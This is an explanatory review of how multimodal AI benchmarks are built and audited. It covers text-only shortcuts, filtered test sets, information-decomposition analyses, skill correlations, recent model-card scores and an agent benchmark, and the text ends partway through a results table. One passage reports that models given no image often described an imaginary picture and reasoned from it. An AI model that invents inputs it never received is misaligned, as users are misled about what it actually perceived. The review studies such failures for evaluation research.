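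2. **Ten options.** Experts increased the number of options from four to as many as ten, using GPT-4o to propose new ones and Claude 3.5 to filter them. They also dropped 70 questions with no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730.
3. **Question inside the image.** Annotators displayed each question on a screen, with varying fonts and backgrounds, and took a screenshot or photograph. The model receives this picture and no separate text.

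A model's MMMU-Pro score is the average of its results on the ten-option version and the version with the question embedded in the image. The table shows the scores of two models of the time at each stage, in percent.

| Version | GPT-4o | LLaVA-OneVision-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Original MMMU (validation set) | 69.1 | 56.8 |
| After the text-only filter | 64.7 | 52.3 |
| With up to ten options | 54.0 | 38.0 |
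| Question inside the image | 49.7 | 24.0 |

Adding options lowered GPT-4o's score by 10.7 points, but some drop was inevitable because lucky guesses became rarer. Random guessing scores 24.9% with the original options and 12.8% with the new ones. If GPT-4o knew the answers to 53% of the questions and guessed the others, its score would fall from about 65% to 59%. Fewer lucky guesses would therefore explain roughly half the drop. The rest may be because the new options were more tempting or the old ones contained clues.

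The third change adds reading to every question, which makes MMMU-Pro more of a combined test. Unlike the other two, it doesn't remove any shortcut, because a model that can read the screenshot can still answer from memory.

Shortcuts survived in MMMU-Pro, where Chandak and colleagues' small model could still pick about half of the correct answers from the options alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on six image and video benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. This ratio isn't corrected for guessing. A model that scores 80% on four-option questions with images and guesses at random without them would keep 25/80, or 31%. But 70% to 80% is far too high for random guessing alone to explain.

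Asadi and colleagues also found that the prompt affects the result. When they left out the image without saying so, models often described a picture that did not exist and reasoned from the description. When they told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell markedly. A test that asks models to guess can therefore miss some of the shortcuts they use in practice.

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Because training on a benchmark's questions can raise text-only accuracy, the score of a model without that training is a minimum estimate of how many questions can be answered without the images.

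### The MMGist audit

In *MMGist* (June 2026), Yuan, Ruan and colleagues searched 23,250 items from 18 widely used benchmarks for ones that models could answer without the image, ones that nearly every model solved, and ones that were faulty.

In the first check, five smaller models from different companies answered every item eight times without the image. Their average text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, which uses school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. Yuan and colleagues removed each item that the models got right more than half the time, or more than 80% of the time for yes/no questions.

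The researchers then ran 12 models of varying strength with the images. Average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of all 23,250 items. Many of these saturated items had already been removed in the first step, and the researchers now removed the rest. CountBench, a counting test, lost 74.1% of its remaining items at this stage.

The third check looked for items that seemed hard only because they were defective. The original set had 695 items that no model solved, and manual review found 27.8% of these, about 193, to be defective. Some had a wrong reference answer, some were ambiguous, and for others the scoring program could not recognise a correct response. Most of the unsolved items were sound, so deleting them all would have removed some of the hardest valid questions. To find faults among the items that had passed the first two steps, Yuan and colleagues used rules to flag 5,477 suspicious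 ones, such as those where most models agreed on an answer other than the reference. Five models checked these in two rounds, and human experts reviewed every item that at least three models marked as faulty.

| Step | Items removed | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Original pool | – | 23,250 |
| Answerable without the image | 9,465 | 13,785 |
| Saturated | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Defective | 1,569 | 7,262 |

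The 7,262 surviving items form a new benchmark, MMGist. Only 15.7% of the MMMU items survived, compared with 96.0% of those from ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles designed to be very difficult.

Filtering out questions that models can answer without the image leaves a test with more surprising pictures than ordinary use. Suppose a benchmark has ten photographs of bananas, nine yellow and one green, with a question about the colour of each. Models without the images will answer "yellow" every time, so the filter removes the nine yellow bananas and keeps the green one, even though a person would have to look at all ten to be sure. The filtered test is better at detecting models that rely on expectation, but it may make models look worse than they are in practice.

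### Why did the ranking barely change?

Yuan and colleagues compared 27 models on the full pool and on MMGist. Average scores fell by 20.3 points, but the order of the models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98). The top three stayed the same, and 21 of the 27 models moved by one place or less.

An example shows how both can be true. Suppose every model answers the same half of a test's items correctly, and on the other half model A scores 60% and model B 40%. Their totals are 80% and 70%. Without the easy half, the totals are 60% and 40%. Both scores fall and the gap doubles, but A is still ahead. The real scores changed in a similar way. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 27 models, fell from 77.3 to 65.2, and Gemma 4 E2B, the weakest on MMGist, fell from 45.5 to 24.0.

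The correlation also somewhat overstates how well the two rankings agree. MMGist's items make up nearly a third of the original pool, so the rankings are partly based on the same questions. The models also range from two billion parameters to some of the strongest systems of early 2026, and almost any reasonable test would put them in roughly the right order. The rankings can disagree on closely matched models. GPT-5 scored 70.0 on the full pool and the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 69.6, but Qwen led by 54.1 to 49.8 on MMGist.

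Yuan and colleagues interpret the 20.3-point drop as a sign that shortcuts and saturated items had inflated the scores. But shortcuts can explain only part of the drop, because removing questions that nearly all models get right lowers the average even if the models answered them by looking carefully at the image.

The filter matters more for a skill profile than for the ranking. The average score for expert knowledge, which comes from MMMU and MMMU-Pro, fell from 72.9% to 40.3%, while the score for visual logic fell only from 31.1% to 22.5%. On the full pool, models seemed more than 40 points better at using expert knowledge with images than at visual logic, but on the filtered items the difference was 18 points.

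### Text, image or both?

Text-only accuracy shows what happens when the image is missing. It doesn't show what a model uses when it has both inputs. Partial information decomposition, a method from information theory, tries to measure this by splitting the information behind an answer into four parts. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) writes it as

*I*(*V*, *L*; *Y*) = *R* + *U*_V + *U*_L + *S*

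*V* is the image, *L* is the text and *Y* is the model's answer. The left side is the mutual information, or how much knowing both inputs reduces uncertainty about the answer. It is measured in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. On the right, *R* is redundant information, which either input provides by itself. *U*_V comes only from the image and *U*_L only from the text. *S* is synergy, which is available only from the two together.

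Four toy tests, each with two equally likely answers, show one part at a time. The middle columns give the information in bits.

| Toy test | Image alone | Text alone | Both | Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red cup and a blue cup, one of them full. "Is the red cup full?" or "Is the blue cup full?" | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergy |
| Random pictures. "What is the capital of Nebraska?" or "What is the capital of Kansas?" | 0 | 1 | 1 | Text only |
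| One cup, full or empty. Always "Is the cup full?" | 1 | 0 | 1 | Image only |
| A map with one of the two states highlighted. The question asks for the capital of that state by name. | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |

In the first test, the picture shows which cup is full, and the question specifies which cup to check. Either input alone leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely, so the image's information about the answer, *R* + *U*_V, and the text's, *R* + *U*_L, are both 0. Since no term can be negative, *R*, *U*_V and *U*_L are all 0, and the whole bit is synergy.

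Real tests mix the four parts, and then the three measurements in the table are not enough to determine four unknowns. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, use a standard definition to settle the matter. They consider every possible joint distribution *Q* of images, texts and answers in which each input on its own is related to the answer exactly as before. Synergy is the real joint information minus the smallest amount that any of these distributions allows:

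*S* = *I*(*V*, *L*; *Y*) − min_Q *I*_Q(*V*, *L*; *Y*)

For the two cups, the minimum is 0, so *S* is again 1.

Xiu and colleagues estimated these quantities for 26 open models. They recorded the probabilities each model gave the answer options with both the image and the text, then with one of them replaced by random noise. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so it describes where a model's decisions come from, whether they are right or wrong.

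Synergy was high on MMBench and POPE. It was lower on PMC-VQA, which asks medical questions, and Reefknot, which tests relations between objects. Information from the text alone mattered more on those two benchmarks. On MMBench and POPE, models with more synergy were usually more accurate, with rank correlations of about 0.75 and 0.74. They also lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image, which suggests that synergy reflects real use of the image.

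Fang and colleagues applied the method to 20 models and added two benchmarks, MMStar, which fell into the high-synergy group, and MMMU, where text dominated. Two models in their results scored nearly the same on MMBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 85.4% and Gemma 3 27B with 84.1%. Qwen's decisions contained 1.10 bits of synergy and 0.63 bits from the text alone, while Gemma's contained 0.15 bits of synergy and 1.78 bits from the text alone. Xiu and colleagues had also found that Gemma 3 models relied more on text than Qwen models did. Accuracy scores don't show this difference, which matters to people who use the models on images that often contradict expectations.

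The method requires a fixed list of possible answers, so neither study could include essays or other free-form responses. Noise is also an unnatural input, and models may react to it in ways that have little to do with the missing picture. *GeoPID* (2026), an October variant of the method, derives the information from the rank of a model's internal matrices and makes no assumption about its distribution.

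### Do combined tests have fewer shortcuts?

Madaan and colleagues compared 23 benchmarks in multiple-choice form by swapping inputs between items. They measured the text's contribution by keeping the question and options but replacing the image with one from another item, and the image's contribution by replacing the question instead. A swapped image, unlike a blank one, is a normal input for the model. The main results come from a majority vote of three Cambrian models.

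| Benchmark | Main content | Points above chance with the wrong image |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | Whether an object is present | About 0 |
| MME | Mostly separate perception tasks | About 0 |
| MMMU | University subjects | 11.4 |
| ChartQA | Charts | 11.7 |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 12.2 |
| ScienceQA | School science | 17.5 |
| GQA | Objects and their relations | 26 |
| AI2D | Science diagrams | 34.9 |

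The number of skills a benchmark's questions require doesn't predict how much models can gain by answering without the image. They gain almost nothing on POPE and MME, although most of those questions need only one or two skills. Both benchmarks pair "yes" and "no" questions about the same pictures, so a model that ignores either the image or the question gains little. Pairing worked less well for VQAv2, which pairs its images. Joshi and colleagues found that models could answer over 70% of its questions without the images.

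Questions that depend on facts are especially likely to be answerable without the image, and many combined tests include knowledge among their skills. The 11.4 points on MMMU may understate the problem for newer models, since the five models in the MMGist audit answered about half of MMMU's questions correctly without images.

Removing questions that can be answered from text alone can leave other shortcuts in place. On MMBench, models scored 41 points above chance when they had the right picture and options but the wrong question. If only one of four options fits the picture, a model can pick it without knowing the question. Madaan and colleagues found the same weakness in MMStar and MMMU-Pro, both of which had passed a text-only filter.

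This seems to contradict Xiu and colleagues, who found that the image alone contributed almost no information on MMBench. The results probably differ because Xiu and colleagues replaced both the question and the options with noise. A model that matches the image to the options and ignores the question would then count as showing synergy, because it needs both the image and some of the text.

Synergy is also different from combining skills in MM-Vet's sense. Answering "Is there a dog in the picture?" requires both the question and the image, but the only skill it uses is recognition. A high synergy score therefore shows that a benchmark tests vision and language together, but not that it tests reading, spatial awareness and arithmetic together.

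### What about MM-Vet?

None of these studies tested MM-Vet, whose free-form answers do not fit a method that requires a fixed list of options. The 2024 paper that introduced MMStar cites MM-Vet but took its items from six other benchmarks.

The free-form format removes every shortcut that depends on answer options, which is partly why Madaan and colleagues recommend open-ended questions. The other shortcuts remain possible, and some of MM-Vet's questions look guessable without the image. Besides the shampoo question, examples include "Is the person bigger than the car?", where "no" is the obvious guess, and a question about the producers in a food web, where a biology student might well name phytoplankton.

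Other questions can't be answered by guessing from the text, and for some the obvious guess is wrong. Nobody could work out from the text alone that the girl at the board will write 14. LLaVA-13B scored 0 on the 11 questions that combine OCR and math, which suggests that those are hard to guess too. In MM-Vet v2's question about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the textbook answer is wrong.

Researchers could check this directly with little effort by running the 218 questions without their images, using the same grader, and subtracting each combination's text-only score from its normal score. The results would be most useful for the larger groups, such as the 26 questions that need OCR and spatial awareness. The prompt would need careful wording, because a model that replies that it can't see an image gets 0 even if it could have guessed "conditioner".

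## Do the skill labels correspond to separate abilities?

A question may be impossible to answer without its image and still reveal little about the skills it is labeled with. Suppose the models that read text best were always best at judging positions and doing math too. Separate scores for OCR, spatial awareness and math would then rank the models in the same order as the total score, and a developer would learn nothing from the breakdown. The breakdown is informative only if models with similar totals have different strengths and weaknesses across skills.

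*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme possibilities: either each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability, or all benchmarks measure one general ability and the remaining variation in scores is noise. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers test many models on many tasks and check how the scores correlate. MM-Vet's six skill scores are poorly suited to this because one question often counts towards several of them, so the evidence comes from other benchmarks.

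### Removing a model's general level

Scores on almost any two tasks are correlated, because strong models do better than weak ones at nearly everything. The table shows four invented models, where "general level" is each model's average score on other tasks.

| Model | General level | Reading | Charts | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 | 23 | 18 |
| B | 40 | 35 | 37 | 46 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 57 | 54 |
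| D | 80 | 85 | 83 | 82 |

Reading scores have a correlation of 0.996 with chart scores and 0.957 with position scores, so all three look like a single ability. Subtracting each model's general level, however, leaves remainders of +5, −5, −5 and +5 for reading, +3, −3, −3 and +3 for charts, and −2, +6, −6 and +2 for positions. Models that read well for their level also do well on charts. The reading remainders have a correlation of 1 with the chart remainders and 0 with the position remainders.

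This is called a partial correlation. In practice, researchers fit a line to the scores instead of simply subtracting. If *x* and *y* are the scores on two tasks and *g* is the general level, the formula is

*r*(*x*, *y* | *g*) = (*r*_xy − *r*_xg · *r*_yg) / √((1 − *r*_xg²)(1 − *r*_yg²))

For reading and positions, the numerator is 0.957 − 0.976 × 0.981, or about 0.

### Thirteen document tasks

*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 45 open models in November 2026. The models did 13 tasks with document pages in five languages. The tasks included copying out text, locating a table, listing the people and places named, answering questions and translating. The average correlation between tasks was 0.66, but it fell to 0.09 after the researchers controlled for each model's general ability, measured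 by its average on the remaining tasks. They conclude that the tasks measure separable skills.

The drop alone does not show this, because one general ability would also produce it. Suppose each task measured the same general ability plus something unrelated to the other tasks, and every pair of tasks had a correlation of 0.66. Controlling for the average of the 11 other tasks would then reduce each pair's correlation to 0.66/(1 + 11 × 0.66), or about 0.08. The correlation would not be exactly 0 because an average of 11 tasks is an imperfect measure of general ability.

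The better evidence for skill labels is that the remaining correlations depend on task type. Gabburo and colleagues sorted the 13 tasks into seven families, such as question answering and classification. The partial correlation averaged 0.38 for the seven pairs of tasks within a family and 0.07 for the 71 pairs from different families. When they shuffled the pairs 20,000 times, only about 0.9% of the shuffles produced a gap this large.

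Shared formats could explain part of that gap. Both classification tasks, for example, require the model to pick from a list of labels, so a model that ignores such instructions fails at both. The extreme case is dots.ocr, a small model specialised in reading documents. It scored 75.6 on copying text but 0.3 on listing names, because it answers every request with its own description of the page layout. The 0.3 reflects a failure to follow instructions and may not measure how well the model recognises names.

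A Qwen model wrote most of the questions and reference answers. Qwen models outscored other models of the same size by 8.7 points on tasks scored by comparing wording with a reference answer, but by only 2.7 points on the two tasks scored in other ways. Some of the score differences that remain after removing general ability therefore reflect how similar a model's style is to that of the reference answers.

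### Tests made for people

Psychologists have long used correlations between tests to decide which abilities are separate in people. They call an ability inferred this way a factor. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts 20 subtests from a 1976 collection of such tests. The resulting benchmark, VisFactor, covers ten factors, including visual memory, finding a figure hidden in a pattern and mentally rotating objects. In the paper-folding test, for example, the model is shown a sheet being folded and punched, and has to work out where the holes will be when the sheet is unfolded.

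Most of the questions are yes-or-no, so the researchers grouped them to make guessing harder. For a question with five options, the model must judge each option separately and get all five right, which random guessing would do about 3% of the time. Of the 39 models in the latest version of the study, GPT-5.5 had the highest average, 55.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 54.0%. University students averaged 78.8% on a sample of the questions.

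The models' strengths differ from people's. GPT-5.5 scored higher than the students on a test of logical relations between categories (96.7% vs. 51.7%) but much lower on finding identical pictures (39.6% vs. 91.7%). Factors found in people may therefore not describe models well.

Even so, the human categories fit to some extent. Subtests of the same factor had an average correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.49 for subtests of different factors. After Yuan and colleagues subtracted each model's average, these figures became 0.23 and −0.06. Subtracting the average forces a model's 20 adjusted scores to add up to zero, so if the subtests were otherwise unrelated and varied equally, every correlation would be −1/19, or about −0.05. The −0.06 is therefore not evidence that models trade one ability for another.

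The study also reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. Alpha measures how consistently a set of tests ranks test-takers. Values above 0.9 count as excellent, but alpha rises with the number of tests. Twenty subtests with an average correlation of 0.5 would have an alpha of (20 × 0.5)/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 0.95, whether they measured one ability or several related ones.

Answering habits also account for some of the agreement between tests within a factor. In three subtests, the researchers asked about both a statement and its negation. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer to both in 84% to 90% of cases. It scored 3.1%, 0% and 0% on the three visual memory tests, all of which use yes/no questions. A few models that answer this way can make the three memory tests look closely related even if visual memory explains little of that relationship.

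A skill label can be misleading. Nearly all the models had perfect scores on associative memory, a test in which they see pictures paired with numbers and must recall the number for a given picture. In a follow-up experiment, Yuan and colleagues replaced the everyday objects with abstract line patterns. On sets of 80 pairs, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93% to 33%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 86% to 10%. The models still did well with unusual pictures that are easy to name, such as a horse on the moon. The test seems to measure the ability to put a picture into words at least as much as the ability to remember a pairing.

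### Near zero with reading, negative with maths

Yuan and colleagues compared VisFactor scores with published results on 13 other benchmarks. The correlation was 0.93 with VisualPuzzles, a set of visual reasoning problems, and 0.81 with MMMU-Pro. It was 0.02 with OCRBench-v2, which tests reading, and −0.49 with MathVista. The researchers take the high correlations as proof that VisFactor measures visual intelligence, and the low ones as proof that it measures something other benchmarks miss.

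Under this interpretation, hardly any result would have counted against the test. The negative correlation with MathVista is particularly odd, since it implies that models better at visual mathematics tend to be worse at basic visual skills. The choice of models is a more likely explanation. The comparison could include only models whose scores appeared in the other benchmarks' papers, so some samples were small. With ten models, a correlation of −0.49 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.86 to +0.20. If the models were at a similar level, the sample would also hide the effect of general ability, which normally makes correlations positive.

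The results for individual factors are even less reliable, because among 130 combinations of ten factors and 13 benchmarks, some correlations will be extreme by chance. Perceptual speed, which VisFactor measures only with the identical pictures test, had a correlation of 0.93 with OCRBench-v2, although VisFactor's overall score had almost no correlation with that benchmark. Joshi and colleagues found similar contrasts among the small models they tested for DatBench, with a correlation of 0.76 between general and math scores but −0.19 between math and spatial scores.

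### Predicting image scores from text scores

*What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) found that text-only benchmarks are a fairly good guide to scores on multimodal ones. It compared the scores of 17 multimodal models on eight image benchmarks, including MM-Vet, with the scores of their underlying language models on eight text benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.79, which suggests that multimodal benchmarks don't mostly measure vision.

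They then trained more than 150 multimodal models on top of 34 language models, using the same design of image encoder and connector and the same training recipe throughout. They predicted the average accuracy *P* on 35 image benchmarks with the formula

*P* = *A* · *S* + (*B*₀ − *B*_m · *S*) · ln *D* + *P*₀

where *S* summarises the language model's text scores, *D* is the amount of multimodal training data, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term is what the language model contributes from the start. The second is what it gains from training on images, which is less for stronger language models. The average error was about 1.3 percentage points, and it was similar for two 72-billion-parameter models that Li and colleagues had left out when fitting the formula.

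Vision may still matter, because the experiment varied only the language model and the amount of training, so those two factors had to account for the differences. Comparing different image encoders might have revealed a large effect. The result shows that much of a multimodal average depends on something that text tests can measure. Part of this is legitimate, because a model needs knowledge and reasoning to use what it sees. Another part may come from questions that models can answer without the image, and a correlation can't separate the two.

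Text skills also do not all carry over equally. Li and colleagues' formula gives positive weight to tests of matching brackets and scientific knowledge, but negative weight to a test of true/false logic. They suggest that developers may have tuned some language models to particular text formats. However, the individual weights are hard to interpret because scores on the text tests are closely related.

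A model can also be much better with text than with pictures. GPT-5.5 scored 82.9% on the parts of the 1976 test collection that need no images and 55.9% on the visual parts. The questions differ, but the gap suggests that an average dominated by language ability could hide a serious visual weakness.

### Finding skills in written solutions

Benchmark designers usually choose the skills first and then label the questions. Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, instead derived the skills from existing questions. GPT-4o wrote a step-by-step solution to each of 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks, most of them multimodal, and named the skill used in every step. It gave each skill several names, from broad to narrow, such as "visual recognition", "symbol identification" and "treble clef recognition".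 The researchers then grouped all questions that shared a skill, regardless of benchmark, and called each group a skill slice.

Pooling the benchmarks helps with the shortage of questions that makes MM-Vet's combinations so unreliable. After the researchers merged near-duplicates, they had 332 slices with at least 100 questions each. To check GPT-4o's skill labels, they mixed them with random skills and asked three other models which skills were relevant to the question. The models accepted 94.1% of GPT-4o's labels. The labels were about as accurate for questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, so a model can often identify the skills a question needs even if it lacks one of them.

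GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were within 0.4% of each other in overall accuracy, but up to about 20% apart on individual slices. Gemini was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass, and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. Chance could produce some large gaps among so many slices. If two models differ on 30 of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points, so 332 independent slices of that size would produce about two gaps of 15 points or more on average. But Gemini's weak slices were nearly all about law and its strong ones about maths and science, which is harder to explain by chance.

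Predicting results on new questions is a stronger test of the profile. Moayeri and colleagues assigned each question to the model with the best record on the skills it needed, leaving that question out of the record. This raised overall accuracy by up to 3.2% compared with using any one of the three models for every question. On the text-only MMLU-Pro, the gain was 3.5% to 6.8%, although most of the record came from questions with images. The labels therefore capture something that carries over between tests. A practical drawback is that someone must work out which skills a new question needs before choosing a model.

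Like MM-Vet's labels, slices can't separate two skills that usually occur together. Moayeri and colleagues therefore turned single solution steps into separate questions. For example, the step "The notes are B and E" becomes "What are the notes?" They asked each question five times, and a model that contradicted itself must have been wrong at least once. Contradictions were more common for skills with low slice scores (correlation −0.68). The check can't detect an error if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, but it can test a skill on its own without new reference answers.

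People can also use the labels to search the 12 benchmarks for questions that test a particular skill. GPT-4o judged the results of these searches relevant much more often than the results of searches by similar wording or images. Moayeri and colleagues also suggest using slices to find skills that are hard in combination, but each of their own slices is based on a single skill.

### Is one score enough?

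The case for relying on the total score is that one factor explains most of the differences between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor accounted for almost 70% in another collection of results, though two further factors were also larger than random data would produce. These are mainly studies of language models, but the correlation of 0.66 between document tasks suggests that one factor explains a similar share of the variance among multimodal models.

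That share depends heavily on which models the researchers include. Suppose the four invented models had general levels of 47, 49, 51 and 53 and kept the same strengths and weaknesses. Their reading scores would be 52, 44, 46 and 58, and their position scores would be 45, 55, 45 and 55. The general level would then explain 17% of the variance in reading, down from 95%, and the correlation between reading and position scores would fall from 0.96 to 0.18. Studies that compare tiny models with the best in the world will find a strong general factor, even if the few models a developer would seriously consider differ mainly in their strengths and weaknesses.

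The samples are also small, and the models in them are closely related. With 45 unrelated models, a true partial correlation of 0 could easily be measured as anything from −0.3 to +0.3. In the document study, 17 of the 45 models belong to the Qwen family, and a model's family explained 85% of the variance in average scores, compared with 41% for its size. In VisFactor, 34 of the 39 models come from five companies. Scores on two skills may correlate in such samples only because one company trained its models well on both. These correlations could change with the next generation of models, since developers can decide to improve one skill without the other.

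A total score is therefore enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but choosing between close competitors depends on their scores for individual tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and the newer Qwen3-VL-235B averaged 66.8 and 66.3 on the document tasks, but the older model led by 13.5 points on locating parts of a page, and the newer one led by 9.0 on questions about tables. Each of these scores is based on more than 2,300 questions, so these two gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who needs one of those two tasks has good reason to choose by that score, even without knowing whether it measures a separate ability.

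## How do the strongest models do on combined visual tasks today?

Google leaves MM-Vet out of the comparisons for its 2026 models. The leader on HyperAI's MM-Vet leaderboard is an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash, several generations older than the Gemini 4 models of late 2026. Google's tables from May to November 2026 list other visual tests, and the selection changes from one release to the next. The tables also omit ZeroBench, the set of very difficult puzzles that passed the MMGist audit almost intact.

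### Exam questions and charts

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), a model card from May, includes scores for MMMU-Pro and for CharXiv, which tests reasoning about scientific charts. A model card is a developer's summary of a model's test results and limits. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), from July, and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), from August, also include CharXiv scores. The table combines the three cards. All scores are percentages, and a dash means the cards give no figure.

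| Model | First listed | MMMU-Pro, no tools | CharXiv, no tools | CharXiv, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May | 83.6 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 81.2 | 84.1 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May | 80.5 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | 75.2 | 82.1 | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July | – | 85.2 | 89.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July | – | 77.0 | 88.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | August | – | 85.9 | – |
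| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August | – | 84.5 | 88.7 |

According to Google's methodology notes, the company ran the Gemini models and Opus 4.7 on MMMU-Pro itself. GPT-4o scored about 52% on the test in 2024, so the best score rose by more than 30 points in under two years. Better vision may not explain all of this gain. Asadi and colleagues found that strong models kept most of their accuracy on such tests without the images. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.5% on MMMU-Pro but got only about two-thirds of MMGist's filtered items right.

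On CharXiv, the ranking depends on whether the models may use tools (probably code that can crop and enlarge parts of a chart). Claude Sonnet 5 gained 11.3 points with tools and Gemini 3.6 Flash gained 4.2, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained nothing. Tools narrowed Sonnet 5's gap behind Gemini 3.6 Flash from 8.2 points to 1.1. CharXiv scores are therefore of little use for choosing between these two models unless we know whether tools were allowed.

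Without tools, the five best scores on CharXiv are all between 84.1% and 85.9%, so it hardly separates these models any more. GDP.pdf, a test with longer documents, does separate them. It requires written answers about dense professional PDF files and grades them against a list of criteria. In August, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 34.0% on GDP.pdf and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 24.7%, although Terra was slightly ahead on CharXiv.

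For Gemini 4, Google DeepMind replaced both older tests with Chartography, which it lists under multimodal understanding. It also brought back Blueprint-Bench 2, a spatial reasoning test from the May card.

| Model | Chartography | Blueprint-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 72.5 | 58.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6 | 54.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0 | 49.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.3 | 51.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.2 | 41.9 |

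Google's newest model comes first on both tests, but Google chose which tests to show. The best Blueprint-Bench 2 score in May was GPT-5.5's 36.2%, which suggests rapid progress since then, though the scales may differ because Google described the May figures as normalized scores and the later ones as similarity scores. The table leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and it doesn't show whether the models could use tools on Chartography.

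### A project instead of a question

Both Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon were tested on the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, a much larger test of combined visual skills that Google DeepMind released on November 10, 2026. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark's 200 office projects, which come from ten sectors, including construction, healthcare and law. The projects are meant for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and use tools. Each project comes with between 2 and 45 files, such as floor plans, circuit diagrams, X-rays and spreadsheets. In 88% of the projects, the agent must deliver a finished file, such as a report, a slide deck or a spreadsheet.

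The 200 projects are private, to keep them out of training data, but Google published ten others as examples. In one of these, the agent has to find the best council-owned roofs for solar panels. It receives nine files and has to:

1. recognise the city, Nottingham, from a map without labels;
2. combine maps of administrative areas, building outlines and heritage sites with data on ground height and sunlight;
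3. look up the council's buildings in a spreadsheet and apply a set of written screening rules;
4. write a Word report with maps and a ranked table of the five best buildings.

In MM-Vet's terms, this task requires recognition, knowledge, OCR, spatial awareness, math and language generation. Another example uses two charts of staff leave, with flows between 15 departments. The agent must trace the flows across both charts and build a spreadsheet that ranks, for each department, which others feed into it most and least often.

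At the start, the agent receives only the instructions and a list of file names. It has four tools, which run code, load a picture for the model to view, search the web, and end the session. To view a PDF page, the agent must first convert it into a picture. It can use up to 250 turns and eight hours.

Professionals with at least five years' experience wrote the projects, and a second expert in the same job checked each one. Google announced that each project takes a professional three to eight hours, as Rijo reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark* (2026). Singh and colleagues, however, describe those hours as the time an expert spent collecting the files, solving the task and writing the grading criteria. If so, the agent's part of the work would take a person less time than the announcement suggests.

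### Seventy checks per project

Each project has its own list of pass-or-fail criteria, 71 on average, with weights from 1 to 5. According to Google's announcement, factual accuracy makes up 75% of the weight and visual design 25%. The score for a project is

score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria) × 100%

If a project had three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, an agent that failed only the second would score 7/10, or 70%. The benchmark's overall score is the average over the 200 projects.

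The headline figure, Climb-WSR, counts only the harder criteria. Singh and colleagues ran four slightly older models three times on every project. A criterion is routine if all four models met it in at least two of their three runs. The remaining 7,888 of the 14,284 criteria are the "climb" criteria that count toward the score. Excluding routine criteria makes differences between strong models easier to see, but it also lowers the scores by design, as MMGist's removal of saturated items did.

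The grader is another agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. It can open the finished files, look at the pages and check the formulas in a spreadsheet. It doesn't receive the project's input files, because each criterion states the correct value or property. Like MM-Vet's grader, it may therefore miss an invented detail that no criterion covers.

To check the grader, three experts judged one result from each of 50 projects. They agreed with each other on 99.8% of judgments and with the grader on 96.2%. Chance alone would produce 57.6% agreement with the grader, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is (96.2 − 57.6) / (100 − 57.6), or 0.91. Such high agreement is plausible because most criteria are factual, but the check used only criteria with weights of 3 or more, so it is weaker evidence of the grader's accuracy on minor points of formatting.

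The grader was more often too generous than too strict. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts had failed and failed 2.1% of those they had passed. If these rates also hold for the climb criteria, and *p* is the share an agent really met, the grader's score will be

0.979*p* + 0.071(1 − *p*)

A measured score of 56.6% would then mean a true score of about 54.5%. This barely affects the ranking as long as the grader makes these mistakes equally often for every model.

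### Four models, nearly tied

| Model | Climb criteria | All criteria | Routine criteria | Average turns | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 56.6 | 73.3 | 95.7 | 129 | $35.28 |
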